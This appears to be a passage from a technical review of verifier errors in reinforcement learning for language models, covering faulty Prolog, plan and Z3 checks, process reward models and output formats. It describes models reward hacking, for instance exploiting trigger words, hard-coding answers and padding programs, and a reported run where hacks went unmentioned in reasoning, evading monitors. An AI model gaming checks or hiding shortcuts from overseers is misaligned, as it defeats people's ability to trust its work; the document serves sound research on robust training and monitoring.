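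Experiments partly support this. Gupta and Joshi report a study that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, so J was 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, against 75.9% with accurate rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. In another study, on writing code, the model scored 20.8 with an accurate verifier. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. Random errors can therefore lower the final result when training has a fixed length, and false positives do more harm than the formula suggests.

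Errors from a Prolog check or a plan validator are rarely random. The same bad list of trains passes every time, and the same missing full stop fails every time, so a model can learn to give the bad answers that pass and to avoid the details that trigger a rejection.

### When errors change what the model learns

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals using deliberately faulty verifiers. Every problem has a known answer, so they could track the models' true accuracy as well as their reward. With an accurate verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

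Consistent false negatives only delayed learning. When one verifier rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to write in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that the language detector didn't classify as English. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

False positives did lasting damage. One verifier passed any answer that contained the word "Certainly", and another passed any that contained "python". Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% and 0.6% respectively, compared with 85.6% under an accurate verifier. With "Certainly", the model opened an ordinary worked solution with that word and stopped improving, because it could earn the reward without getting the sum right. With "python", it wrote code and then guessed the output instead of doing the arithmetic.

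Egashira and colleagues predict such outcomes by calculating C(t), the average advantage that answers containing a trigger t would have received from an accurate verifier. When a trigger was common at the start and C(t) was negative, training collapsed. When C(t) was positive, training tended to level off early. Rare triggers with a negative C(t) tended to disappear.

The verifier's overall error rate poorly predicted how well the trained models performed. One verifier accepted answers within a set distance of the true sum, above or below. When the researchers halved this range so that only overestimates or only underestimates passed, the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the models ended up worse. They suggest that a one-sided range steadily pushes a model toward guessing too high or too low.

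An accurate verifier would always reject a list of trains, which should make the list disappear like other rare, unhelpful triggers if some other answers to the puzzle pass. But if every answer to a hard puzzle fails, the whole group gets an advantage of 0, and C(t) is 0 for that puzzle instead of negative. This could explain why shortcuts were concentrated in the harder tiers.

### How reward can rise while correctness falls

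Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a general account of this process. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Assuming the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 20% to 40%. The reward has gone up, but the share of correct answers has fallen from 40% to 36%. Writing a dot for the rate of change, correctness falls whenever

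$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

The left side is the correctness lost as a larger share of accepted answers is wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because more answers pass.

They then ask when the ratio of accepted wrong answers to correct ones grows. Let G stand for correct answers, H for wrong answers that pass and N for rejected ones. For each group, let s̄ be the direction in which a small change to the model's weights most increases the logarithm of that group's probability. If z is the logarithm of the ratio of H to G, then

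$$\dot{z} = p(1-p)\left[(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) + q\,\|\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G\|^2\right]$$

The product of the two differences can be negative, but it is positive if moving the model from rejected answers toward correct ones also favours wrong answers that pass. In the train puzzles, for instance, learning to write valid Prolog might help a model write lists even more than it helps it write rules. The last term is never negative, and it increases with q. Wrong answers that already earn much of the reward also have more influence on the next update.

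A simple case makes this easier to see. If a model chooses among three answers, one of each type, and has a separate adjustable score for each, the formula reduces to

$$\dot{z} = (1-p)(p_H - p_G)$$

where p_H and p_G are the probabilities of the wrong accepted answer and the correct one. If the model lists the trains 20% of the time and finds the rule 10% of the time, listing gains ground. If the percentages are reversed, the rule gains ground. A language model's weights affect all its answers at once, so its behaviour is less predictable. In one of the paper's simulations, training began with 30% of accepted answers wrong, and correctness rose for a while before it fell.

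### Why leaky tests did little harm in one study

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examines errors that were already present in a test suite rather than planted by researchers. MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them. An extended version has about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO for 400 steps, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the extended set in another five. Zhang registered the main comparisons before collecting the data.

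The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On tasks left out of training, models rewarded using the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those rewarded using the original tests, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The study could not reliably detect a true difference below about 1.5 points, but it ruled out a large one for models of this size and runs of this length.

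The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed flat over the run. Before training, the models already produced the same characteristic wrong outputs on 9 of the 11 most persistent problem tasks. Two other small models gave similar results. Their share of wrong programs showed no growth in runs of 800 steps, although a modest rise in one of them could have gone undetected. Zhang concludes that the tests rewarded errors the models already made and did not teach them to exploit the gaps.

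Differences in model size and task difficulty may partly explain why OLMo-3-7B learned to exploit the train check within 500 steps, but the verifiers' errors also differed. A list of trains passes on every puzzle, while a wrong program that passes a weak Python test on one task is no help on the next. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the wider literature that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find the error and repeat it.

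By that standard, a missing precondition in a domain file is more dangerous than a gap in one program's tests, because it allows the same impossible action in every problem that uses the file. None of these experiments trained a model against such a file, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### What audits can repair

The training record may not reveal any of this. Moya and colleagues prove that a monitor limited to the prompts, answers, verdicts and weight updates can't reliably determine whether the accepted answers include errors. The verifier could give the same verdicts under a standard of correctness that makes every accepted answer right and under one that makes some of them wrong. Training would proceed identically in both cases and leave the same record, so distinguishing them requires information from outside the verifier. The renaming test supplies such information by using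 the fact that a proper rule shouldn't depend on what the trains are called.

An audit supplies it case by case, by establishing whether a particular accepted answer is really correct. Moya and colleagues use the results to adjust each update to the weights θ:

$$\dot{\theta} = g_R - \lambda P_\perp \nabla p_{H_A}$$

The first term, g_R, is the ordinary update that raises the reward. The gradient ∇p_{H_A} is the direction that would make the audited errors more likely, so subtracting it makes them less likely. P_⊥ removes any part of this correction that would change how fast acceptance rises, and λ sets the correction's strength. If the correction doesn't change the acceptance rate, any probability it takes from wrong accepted answers must go to correct accepted ones.

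They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B with a task in which the model replaces the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong. Copying the hint therefore earned the reward. These are the results on test prompts after 20 rounds of training:

| Training | Correct |
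|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% |
| GRPO with a quarter of accepted answers audited | 95.2% |
| GRPO with all accepted answers audited | 97.2% |

With GRPO alone, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but almost none were correct. The setup made the problem severe because the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were wrong answers that pass the verifier. The setup also made the repair easier because every audit was accurate and the verifier never rejected a correct answer.

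People also couldn't audit a quarter of the accepted answers in a large training run. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million answers, so if the verifier had accepted half of them, a quarter of those would have been more than 650,000. A program that renames the trains could check every one.

Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler schedule, in which an accurate verifier replaced the faulty one at regular intervals. Using the accurate verifier on one step in ten repaired most of the damage in the runs that had levelled off early. The "python" run still collapsed at that rate, and only using the accurate verifier on every second step prevented the collapse. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger after the repair, but they learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, which satisfied both verifiers.

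Auditing the verifier before training can take fewer resources. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran them through both sets of tests. The share of passing programs that failed the extra tests predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 training tasks would have removed about half of the false positives. For a Prolog check, a developer could run an untrained model's programs with changed numbers or renamed objects. But this kind of audit covers only what the model writes before training. It would probably have missed the train lists in Helff and colleagues' experiment, where the gap between the two checks appeared only halfway through the run.

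The stricter check can be wrong too. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and confirmed only 47.6% as wrong. The rest included correct programs that the extra tests had rejected, programs tested on inputs that the task didn't allow, and programs that had run out of time. The share confirmed as wrong had been 68.8% under the audit's first written rules, and it fell as closer inspection cleared more programs.

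## Does the check reach the written reasoning or only the final output?

An outcome check covers only the final output, such as the number a Prolog program returns or a finished plan. Many models first write ordinary text, which the check doesn't cover. Outcome-only GRPO reinforces this text along with a right answer, even if the text makes no sense. A step check scores the intermediate steps as well. Verma and colleagues did this for plans by comparing each state their model wrote with the correct one. For arguments in ordinary language, researchers translate each step into logic and use a solver to test whether it follows from the earlier steps.

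### A right answer with a bad second step

One such solver is Z3, a program from Microsoft Research that looks for a situation in which all the formulas in a given set are true. To test whether a conclusion C follows from premises Γ, a script gives Z3 the premises together with the denial of C:

$$\Gamma \models C \iff \Gamma \cup \{\neg C\}\ \text{is unsatisfiable}$$

If no situation makes all of these formulas true, C follows. If Z3 finds one, that situation is a counterexample. Z3 may also run out of time, since no program can settle every question in first-order logic.

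Suppose a model has to work out whether Ada, a hospital nurse, has a badge. The problem gives four rules. Every nurse wears gloves, and everyone who works in the laboratory wears gloves. Every nurse has a badge, and everyone who works in the laboratory has a badge. With N for "is a nurse", G for "wears gloves", L for "works in the laboratory" and B for "has a badge", the premises are

$$N(ada),\quad \forall x\,(N(x) \to G(x)),\quad \forall x\,(L(x) \to G(x)),\quad \forall x\,(N(x) \to B(x)),\quad \forall x\,(L(x) \to B(x))$$

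The table shows the model's three steps and what Z3 finds when it denies each one while assuming the premises and the earlier steps.

| Step | Formula | Result of denying it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ada is a nurse, so she wears gloves. | G(ada) | no possible situation | follows |
| 2. Laboratory workers wear gloves, so Ada works in the laboratory. | L(ada) | possible: Ada is a gloved nurse on a ward | does not follow |
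| 3. Laboratory workers have badges, so Ada has a badge. | B(ada) | no possible situation | follows |

Ada does have a badge, because every nurse has one. But step 2 applies a rule backwards, and step 3 relies on step 2. An outcome check gives this answer a score of 1. A step check that requires every step to be valid gives it 0, and one that gives credit for each valid step gives it 2/3.

Whether step 3 gets credit depends on which statements the script gives Z3 as assumptions. If the script removes step 2 after it fails, step 3 still passes because the premises about nurses entail it, even though the model never used those premises. To reject step 3, the script would have to limit Z3 to the premises the step cites and earlier steps that passed.

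Keeping failed steps as assumptions is riskier when they contradict the premises. If step 2 had been "Ada does not wear gloves", no situation could satisfy all the assumptions, and Z3 would report that any later step follows, including "Ada is a surgeon".

Rewarding the fraction of valid steps also rewards padding. Adding seven restatements of "Ada is a nurse" to the argument above would raise a model's score from 2/3 to 9/10, because Z3 accepts any step that follows, even a useless one.

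### Turning sentences into formulas

Z3 takes formulas as input, so something has to translate the model's sentences first. Chen, Cao and Pan (2025) fine-tuned a small language model to extract the problem's constraints and the reasoning steps from a longer answer. A symbolic solver or another language model then checks each step. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) extracts a structured record of the steps from the model's reasoning. A fixed parser converts the logical expressions in that record for Z3, Lean 4 or the theorem prover Prover9. The last entry in the record is the final answer, so the same record is used to check both the steps and the outcome.

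A mistranslation can make a bad step pass or a good one fail, just as a faulty domain file can with plans. People also leave obvious premises unstated in ordinary arguments, so a prover would reject many sensible steps if they were translated strictly. *Training LLMs with LogicReward for Faithful and Rigorous Reasoning* (2025) therefore includes implicit assumptions in the translation, then checks that each step uses information actually given and that a theorem prover accepts it. The risk is that an added assumption hides a mistake. Step 2 of the argument about Ada would pass if the translation added the assumption "everyone who wears gloves works in the laboratory".

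### Two experiments with Z3 rewards

Two papers from ICLR 2026 workshops describe using Z3 to reward reasoning steps during GRPO. Both report training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and testing it on ProntoQA and FOLIO. FOLIO asks whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown given some premises.

Z3 can distinguish these three answers by checking the conclusion and its denial separately. If the premises rule out the denial, the conclusion is true. If they rule out the conclusion, it is false. If they rule out neither, the answer is "unknown", as with the statement that Ada works in the laboratory, which Prolog's negation as failure would treat as false.

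*Logic-Verified GRPO* gave each step credit according to its formal validity and compared the result with GRPO that rewarded only the outcome. Both methods raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points over the untrained model. They differed on the questions whose correct answer is "unknown":

| Training | "Unknown" questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| GRPO, outcome only | 38.9% |
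| GRPO, Z3-checked steps | 55.6% |

The paper describes this as better calibration and suggests that step rewards teach a model to tell whether a valid proof exists. Outcome-only training raised overall accuracy but slightly lowered it on these questions, so the overall gain must have come from questions whose answer is true or false. That fits the paper's suggestion, because a model that is free to write invalid proofs can always reach a definite answer.

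However, the sample may be as small as 36 questions. All three percentages fit that number, which would mean 15 correct answers for the untrained model, 14 after outcome-only training and 20 with step rewards. A model can also score higher on these questions just by answering "unknown" more often, so the figures are weak evidence of calibration without its error rate on the other questions.

*Rubric as Reward* divided the reward into separately weighted criteria. With c_k for the score on criterion k and w_k for its weight, a reward of this kind has the form

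$$R = \sum_k w_k\, c_k$$

The rubric has five criteria. A program can check three: whether the answer is correct, whether Z3 accepts the steps, and whether the output has the right format. The other two, whether the argument makes good use of the premises and whether it is complete, require judgement. The paper compares five reward schemes on 166 hard problems from FOLIO and ProntoQA. With the best scheme, which scored the checkable criteria separately, the model answered 86 problems correctly (51.8%), compared with 75 for the untrained model. This 6.6-point difference could be due to chance. Combining the same signals into a single score gave worse results.

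Schemes with almost the same accuracy produced noticeably different reasoning, and reinforcement learning improved the criteria that a program could check while the other two criteria got worse. The paper calls this an "optimization tax". The argument about Ada shows how this can happen. A model could avoid the error in step 2 by writing only "Ada is a nurse" and "Ada has a badge". Z3 would accept both statements, but a reader would have to find the rule that connects them. The evidence for the decline is weaker than the evidence for the improvement because it depends on judgement.

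A correct answer of "unknown" is also a problem for step rewards, because it has no proof to check. *VeriLogic* (2026), which uses Lean 4 to verify proofs during GRPO, has the model write three reasoning paths and gives each its own reward. The reward for the "unknown" path leaves out the verification term. A solver could verify an "unknown" answer by finding two situations that satisfy the premises, one where the conclusion is true and one where it is false.

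### Training a model to judge steps

Most reasoning never reaches a solver because nobody can reliably translate it into a form the solver can check. The common alternative is a process reward model, a neural network that reads a solution and scores each step. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou) warns that these models are opaque, can be biased and are open to reward hacking. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports reward hacking in a model trained directly on combined step scores. The scores rose while the verifier's results on the final answers stayed flat. The paper's remedy keeps the step scores but makes their use depend on the verifier.

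A judge is also limited by the quality of its training labels. In PRM800K, a widely used collection, human annotators labeled the steps of mathematical solutions, but they only had to agree with reference labels more than 75% of the time. Math-Shepherd's labels are generated by cutting a solution off after a step, having a model finish it several times, and measuring how often the final answer is right. This measures whether the step is useful to the model, but a wrong step can still lead to a right answer.

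Planning problems offer exact labels. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Raffaele Pisano and Roberto Navigli generated 984,974 labelled steps from 14,714 problems in eleven PDDL domains. Their program starts at a problem's initial state, samples random actions, labels each one, and then moves forward by one action of an optimal plan. It repeats this until it reaches the goal. Templates turn the actions into sentences. There are five labels:

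| Label | Meaning | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable | a precondition is false | 0 | picking up a block that has another on top |
| Dead end | the goal is now out of reach | 0.25 | pushing a box into a corner it can't leave |
| Backtracking | the best continuation returns to an earlier state | 0.5 | picking up an irrelevant block, then having to put it back |
| Suboptimal | legal, but on no shortest plan | 0.75 | taking a longer route to the goal |
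| Optimal | on at least one shortest plan | 1 | unstacking the block that is in the way |

The label therefore covers more than validity. A plan validator could identify only the actions in the top row. The other four labels require a planner, here Fast Downward, to find the shortest plan from the state the action leads to.

The researchers trained judges on PRM800K or Math-Shepherd, with and without the planning data, and also trained an existing judge, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on the planning data. Each judge had to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. They were tested on ProcessBench, which covers mathematics, on MR-Ben, which covers several subjects including medicine and physics, and on Rooms, a planning domain left out of training. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a judge that approves every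 solution scores 0.

| Judge | ProcessBench | MR-Ben | Rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, PRM800K | 60.6 → 62.9 | 30.9 → 36.8 | 25.7 → 80.7 |
| Llama 8B, PRM800K | 46.9 → 49.3 | 28.1 → 37.2 | 63.7 → 79.1 |
| Qwen 7B, Math-Shepherd | 30.4 → 44.0 | 8.2 → 22.5 | 0.0 → 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 → 73.6 | 32.8 → 35.9 | 17.3 → 90.3 |

The gains on Rooms are large, even though the judges had never seen that domain. The paper's headline gain of 13.4% makes the improvement in mathematics look much larger than it is, because it averages relative gains and Math-Shepherd's 45% accounts for most of it. The average gain is 4.6 points, and the strongest judge gained 0.1 points. Scores on some of the hardest mathematics problems fell. The Qwen judge trained on PRM800K, for example, dropped from 53.2 to 51.6. The judges also tended to reject more correct solutions to hard problems, which suggests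 that planning data made them more likely to reject solutions in general, as well as better at spotting errors.

The gains outside mathematics are more impressive, since planning problems involve no medicine or physics. Pisano and Navigli read 100 examples and report that the judges became better at noticing unjustified assumptions. They suggest that checking preconditions teaches this habit, though part of the gain could also come from more training data. All these tests measure how well a judge finds errors. They don't show what a language model would learn from the judge's scores, and a learned judge remains open to reward hacking no matter how exact its training labels were.

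### Do right answers need valid steps?

Step rewards would be a natural way to improve accuracy if models reached right answers through valid steps. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using a task where a program can check every written step. They trained small models from scratch, each with about 380 million parameters, to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Each model wrote out an A*-style search before giving the path.

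A* keeps an "open" list of cells to explore and a "closed" list of cells it has dealt with. It always takes the open cell n with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. Suppose the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5). The written search, or trace, might begin:

```
close 1 3 c0 c3
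create 1 4 c1 c2
close 1 4 c1 c2
```

The first line closes the start cell, which is 0 moves from the start and at least 3 from the goal. The next line adds the neighbouring cell (1, 4) to the open list, and the last line closes that cell. The validator replays these operations on its own open and closed lists. It rejects the trace if an operation enters a wall, adds a cell that isn't next to the last closed one, or closes a cell that isn't open. It also rejects a trace that never reaches the goal or that leads to a different path from the model's answer.

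Models that had learned from 500,000 correct traces often found a path after an invalid search. On mazes with randomly placed walls, 56.2% of one model's paths were correct, and 81.1% of those had a valid trace. On mazes without loops, 79.9% of another model's paths were correct, and about 97% of those had a valid trace. In a separate test on larger searches, only about half of the correct paths had valid traces.

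These percentages somewhat overstate how flawed the traces are, because a single error invalidates a whole trace. A trace of 300 operations, each correct 99.7% of the time, would be valid only about 41% of the time. The researchers also call the link between valid traces and correct answers weak, but the share of valid traces among correct answers can't show this without the share among wrong answers for comparison.

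In their next experiment, whose result is harder to dismiss, they shuffled the traces between problems, so that each maze came with its correct path but the search trace from an unrelated maze. Models trained on this data wrote no valid traces. The table shows the percentage of correct paths on new mazes of the kind each model had trained on, before and after 140 steps of GRPO.

| Mazes | Training traces | Correct paths before GRPO | Correct paths after | Valid traces among correct paths, before → after |
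|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | correct | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| No loops | shuffled | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Random walls | correct | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Random walls | shuffled | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

The shuffled traces worked at least as well as the correct ones. But some kind of trace was essential, since a model trained on loop-free mazes without traces found only 10% of the paths. When the researchers shuffled only some of the traces in a smaller dataset, accuracy dipped and then recovered as the shuffled share approached 100%. They conclude that the traces' consistency matters more than their correctness.

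The most relevant result for verifiable rewards is GRPO's effect on the random-wall model trained on correct traces. Before GRPO, about 46% of its answers had both a correct path and a valid trace (0.562 × 0.811). Afterwards about 39% did, although far more of the paths were correct. The additional correct paths therefore came with invalid traces, and some of the valid traces were lost. The same training slightly improved the traces on loop-free mazes, so an outcome reward doesn't always damage the written steps, but it doesn't protect them either.

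### Do the steps show how the model got there?

An irrelevant trace can help because a language model does some computation at every token it writes, and later tokens can use the results. The trace may give the model more computation to use on its maze, even if the words describe a different one. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes a related view, in which the tokens carry the state of a computation from one step to the next and need not mean the same thing to the model as they do to an English reader.

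In other tasks, the content of the written steps matters a great deal. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) studied multiplication and dynamic programming, a method that builds a solution from the answers to smaller problems. Removing everything except numbers and symbols from the steps made little difference, which suggests that the model relies on the intermediate results and much less on the words connecting them. If so, a check on those results would test something the model uses, but a check on whether the sentences form a good argument might not.

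A valid written argument doesn't show how the model reached its answer. The model may have followed the argument, or it may have found the answer in some other way and written an argument that fits. A solver can't distinguish between these cases because the formulas are the same in both. Valmeekam and colleagues claim that nothing guarantees that written steps have a readable meaning, though they don't deny that the steps can have one. They consider it unwise to rely on such text for monitoring in critical settings. Their main evidence comes from small models trained on artificial traces, but the results were largely similar when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which had already learned ordinary language.

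### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Large models often mention their shortcuts in their reasoning, which makes it useful for detecting reward hacking. Google accidentally put training pressure on that text by basing a penalty for shortcuts on the reasoning as well as the solution.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

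In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions stayed roughly constant. This is the best evidence that penalizing the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. But it was one small run, and nearly two thirds of the hacks at the end came with some mention. Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would still have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

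A Z3 reward differs from Google's penalty because it scores whether steps follow and has no rule against admitting a shortcut. But it too depends on the reasoning the model writes down. If a model guesses an answer and then writes a valid proof of it, it gets the same reward as if it had worked the answer out. The sentence "I am guessing here" can't pass as a deduction, and a script that counts it as a failed step makes the model less likely to write it again. Step rewards could therefore make the model's arguments both better and less candid. Neither Z3 experiment measured this.

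How much that matters depends on what the text is for. A reader who wants a proof can use any valid one, however the model produced it, and checking each step is a good way to get one. A developer who wants to find out whether the model is taking shortcuts needs text that training has not pushed toward looking sound. A training setup could serve both by letting the model reason freely before it writes a separate proof, and applying the step reward only to the proof. *VeriLogic* already assigns separate credit to different parts of an answer, although its reward for the overall outcome still applies to every token. With the step reward limited to the proof, the free reasoning would face no direct pressure to look valid, but training would still reinforce whatever reasoning came before a successful answer.

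## How does the required output format change what a model learns?

If a model may reason freely before it writes the part that a program checks, it can do all the work in the free part. Mellgren and colleagues trained a model with this layout. It wrote its reasoning in prose and then a Prolog program, and the reward covered the program's result and the layout but not the quality of the reasoning. In one of their test problems, Louise has to bake 60 cakes and does so in several stages. Their most accurate model worked out in seven numbered steps of prose that 10 cakes were left. Its program then loaded a library and stated the answer:

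```
solve(C) :- C = 10.
```

The number is right and would earn full marks for correctness, but the program contains nothing about the problem.

### Four prompts and three rewards

Mellgren and colleagues, who published the final version of their study in July 2026, tested how the prompt and the reward affect the Prolog programs a model writes. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open-weight model with three billion parameters, on 1,750 GSM8K problems. Every prompt asked for prose reasoning followed by a program using CLP(Q), a Prolog library that solves equations written in curly braces.

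The "minimal" prompt gave a template whose only rule was `solve(X) :- {X = final numeric answer}`. The "stepwise" prompt asked for numbered reasoning steps and predicates for any constants or intermediate values the program needed. The "reflective" prompt added a review of the reasoning before the program. The "declarative" prompt required a named fact for every number in the problem, such as `days(5)`, and banned numbers from the `solve` rule.

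The basic reward gave 2 points for the right number, 1 for a wrong number and 0.5 for a program that ran without producing one. Syntax and layout could add 2.5 points, so a program with perfect syntax and layout but a wrong number could earn 3.5 out of 4.5. *What Broke & Why* describes training runs in which format points like these push the total reward up while accuracy stays at zero. GRPO limits the problem because points cancel out when every answer in a group earns them. Once the model has learned the layout, its answers differ in reward only by correctness, provided some are correct.

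The "similarity" reward added marks for resembling a reference program and reusing its predicate names. The "structure" reward also gave marks for extra predicates and for equations in curly braces, and cut those marks by 80% if `solve` simply set the answer to a number.

Mellgren and colleagues call a program structurally valid if it has at least one predicate besides `solve` and at least one equation in curly braces. They tested the models with a single try and with up to 20 tries. In two other modes, the model could call Prolog and see the result. One mode kept the whole conversation, and the other started over after repeated failures.

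### Does structure cost accuracy?

The table gives the results on 375 validation problems, in percent. "Structured" means structurally valid.

| Prompt | Reward | Accuracy, 1 try | Structured, 1 try | Accuracy, up to 20 tries | Structured, up to 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | basic | 77.87 | 0.00 | 85.33 | 0.27 |
| Minimal | structure | 82.67 | 0.27 | 82.93 | 0.00 |
| Stepwise | basic | 85.33 | 1.07 | 89.87 | 1.60 |
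| Stepwise | structure | 64.27 | 66.93 | 83.73 | 89.60 |
| Reflective | basic | 74.40 | 0.80 | 88.53 | 1.33 |
| Reflective | structure | 72.00 | 76.27 | 87.73 | 91.47 |
| Declarative | basic | 34.40 | 49.60 | 66.93 | 94.67 |
| Declarative | structure | 26.27 | 42.40 | 62.40 | 90.40 |

Mellgren and colleagues conclude that accuracy trades off against auditability, or how easily a reader can trace and check the program's reasoning. They compare their most accurate setup, which scored 89.87% with almost no structure, with highly structured declarative setups that scored only 62% to 74%. These setups differ in prompt as well as reward.

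The trade-off is much less regular when the prompt is held fixed. Under the stepwise prompt with up to 20 tries, the structure reward raised structural validity from 1.60% to 89.60% and lowered accuracy by 6.1 points, or 23 problems. Under the reflective prompt, it raised structural validity from 1.33% to 91.47% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, or three problems, which could easily be chance. Each configuration had a single training run, so luck may explain some of the difference between the two prompts, but the reflective result shows that a model can gain structural validity without losing much accuracy.

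The drop is larger with a single try, at 21 points under the stepwise prompt. Retrying recovers most of it. The script retries only when a program returns no number, so much of the drop must come from programs that failed to return one, and longer programs have more chances to fail.

With the declarative prompt, the programs' structure came from the prompt rather than the structure reward. The paper's text attributes a rise in structural validity from 49.60% to 94.67% under this prompt to the structure reward, but its results table lists both figures under the basic reward, the higher one with more tries. The structure reward slightly lowered structural validity under this prompt. Retrying improved accuracy less than structural validity, because about a third of the final programs ran but returned a wrong number.

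The basic reward did not always give the highest accuracy, although the paper also states that it consistently did. The structure reward scored higher than the basic reward under the minimal prompt with one try (82.67% against 77.87%), and the similarity reward scored higher under the declarative prompt with up to 20 tries (73.60% against 66.93%).

Under the minimal prompt, even the structure reward produced almost no valid structure. A model that follows that prompt's template never writes a second predicate, and GRPO can reinforce only what appears in some of the sampled answers. The structure marks did rise late in this run, perhaps because equations earn marks even in a program that is invalid because it has no extra predicate.

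Mellgren and colleagues describe the reliance on prose as reward hacking, because the reward was meant to encourage symbolic reasoning and checked only the answer. That description fits the stepwise prompt better than the minimal one, whose template asks for exactly this kind of program. In the interactive modes, the error message contained a similar template. In one example about a man's 36 pets, the model first wrote separate predicates for dogs, cats and bunnies, but the program returned no number. After the error message, it replaced them all with one line:

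```
solve(X) :- {X = 36 - (0.25 * 36 + 0.50 * 36)}.
```

This returns 9, the right answer. Under the declarative prompt and basic reward, structural validity was about 73% in the interactive modes, compared with 94.67% with up to 20 separate tries. The template in the error message may partly explain the difference.

### Structure without a model of the problem

The structure score is a proxy too. If P is the number of predicates besides `solve` and C is the number of equations in curly braces, the score before any penalty is

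$$S = \min(0.25P,\ 0.75) + \min(0.30C,\ 0.90)$$

Take the earlier problem of three boxes of four pens, with five pens given away. This program returns the right answer, 7:

```
:- use_module(library(clpq)).
a(7).
b(0).
c(0).
solve(X) :- a(A), b(B), c(C), {Y = A + B}, {Z = Y + C}, {X = Z}.
```

The padded program above has three extra predicates and three equations, so it gets the maximum score of 1.65. It also avoids the hard-coding penalty because the 7 is in a fact, not in `solve`. The rule `solve(X) :- {X = 3*4 - 5}.` calculates the answer, but it gets at most 0.30 and counts as structurally invalid. Mellgren and colleagues don't report finding such padded programs, but their score can't distinguish them from programs that really model a problem.

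A program can also look auditable and state the wrong facts. One of their sample outputs, from the declarative prompt, concerns Walter, who spends three quarters of his weekly pay on schooling. It begins:

```
working_days(Walter, 5).
hours_per_day(Walter, 4).
hourly_wage(Walter, 5).
```

The capital W makes `Walter` a variable, so these lines mean that everyone works five days a week, four hours a day, for five dollars an hour. The program still returns the correct 75 dollars because the problem has only one worker.

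The weights in the structure reward may also have affected accuracy. During training, the weight on correctness rose from 0.15 to 0.45 and the weight on structure from 0.15 to 0.25. The final score doubles the weighted sum, and a wrong number still gets half the marks for correctness. If each component runs from 0 to 1, a right number initially added 0.15 more to the score than a wrong one, while full marks for structure added 0.30. By the end, these figures were 0.45 and 0.50. A well-structured program with a wrong answer could therefore score about as well as an unstructured program with the right one.

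### Reward compared with imitation

Mellgren and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on reference Prolog programs. Here are the results under the stepwise prompt, in percent:

| Training | Accuracy, 1 try | Structured, 1 try | Accuracy, up to 20 tries | Structured, up to 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.60 | 64.27 | 65.07 | 66.13 |
| GRPO, basic reward | 85.33 | 1.07 | 89.87 | 1.60 |
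| GRPO, structure reward | 64.27 | 66.93 | 83.73 | 89.60 |

The paper compares the models in the first two rows, but they learned different things. The supervised model tried to represent problems in Prolog and often failed, while the model trained with the basic reward mostly solved them in prose. The model trained with the structure reward is a fairer comparison to the supervised model. With one try, it wrote about as many structured programs and was three times as accurate. This is the study's best evidence that a reward can improve the Prolog itself.

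The supervised model may have been undertrained, however, since it had one pass through 1,750 examples with settings chosen for GRPO. It also did much better, at 79.20%, when it could see Prolog's error messages in one continuous conversation.

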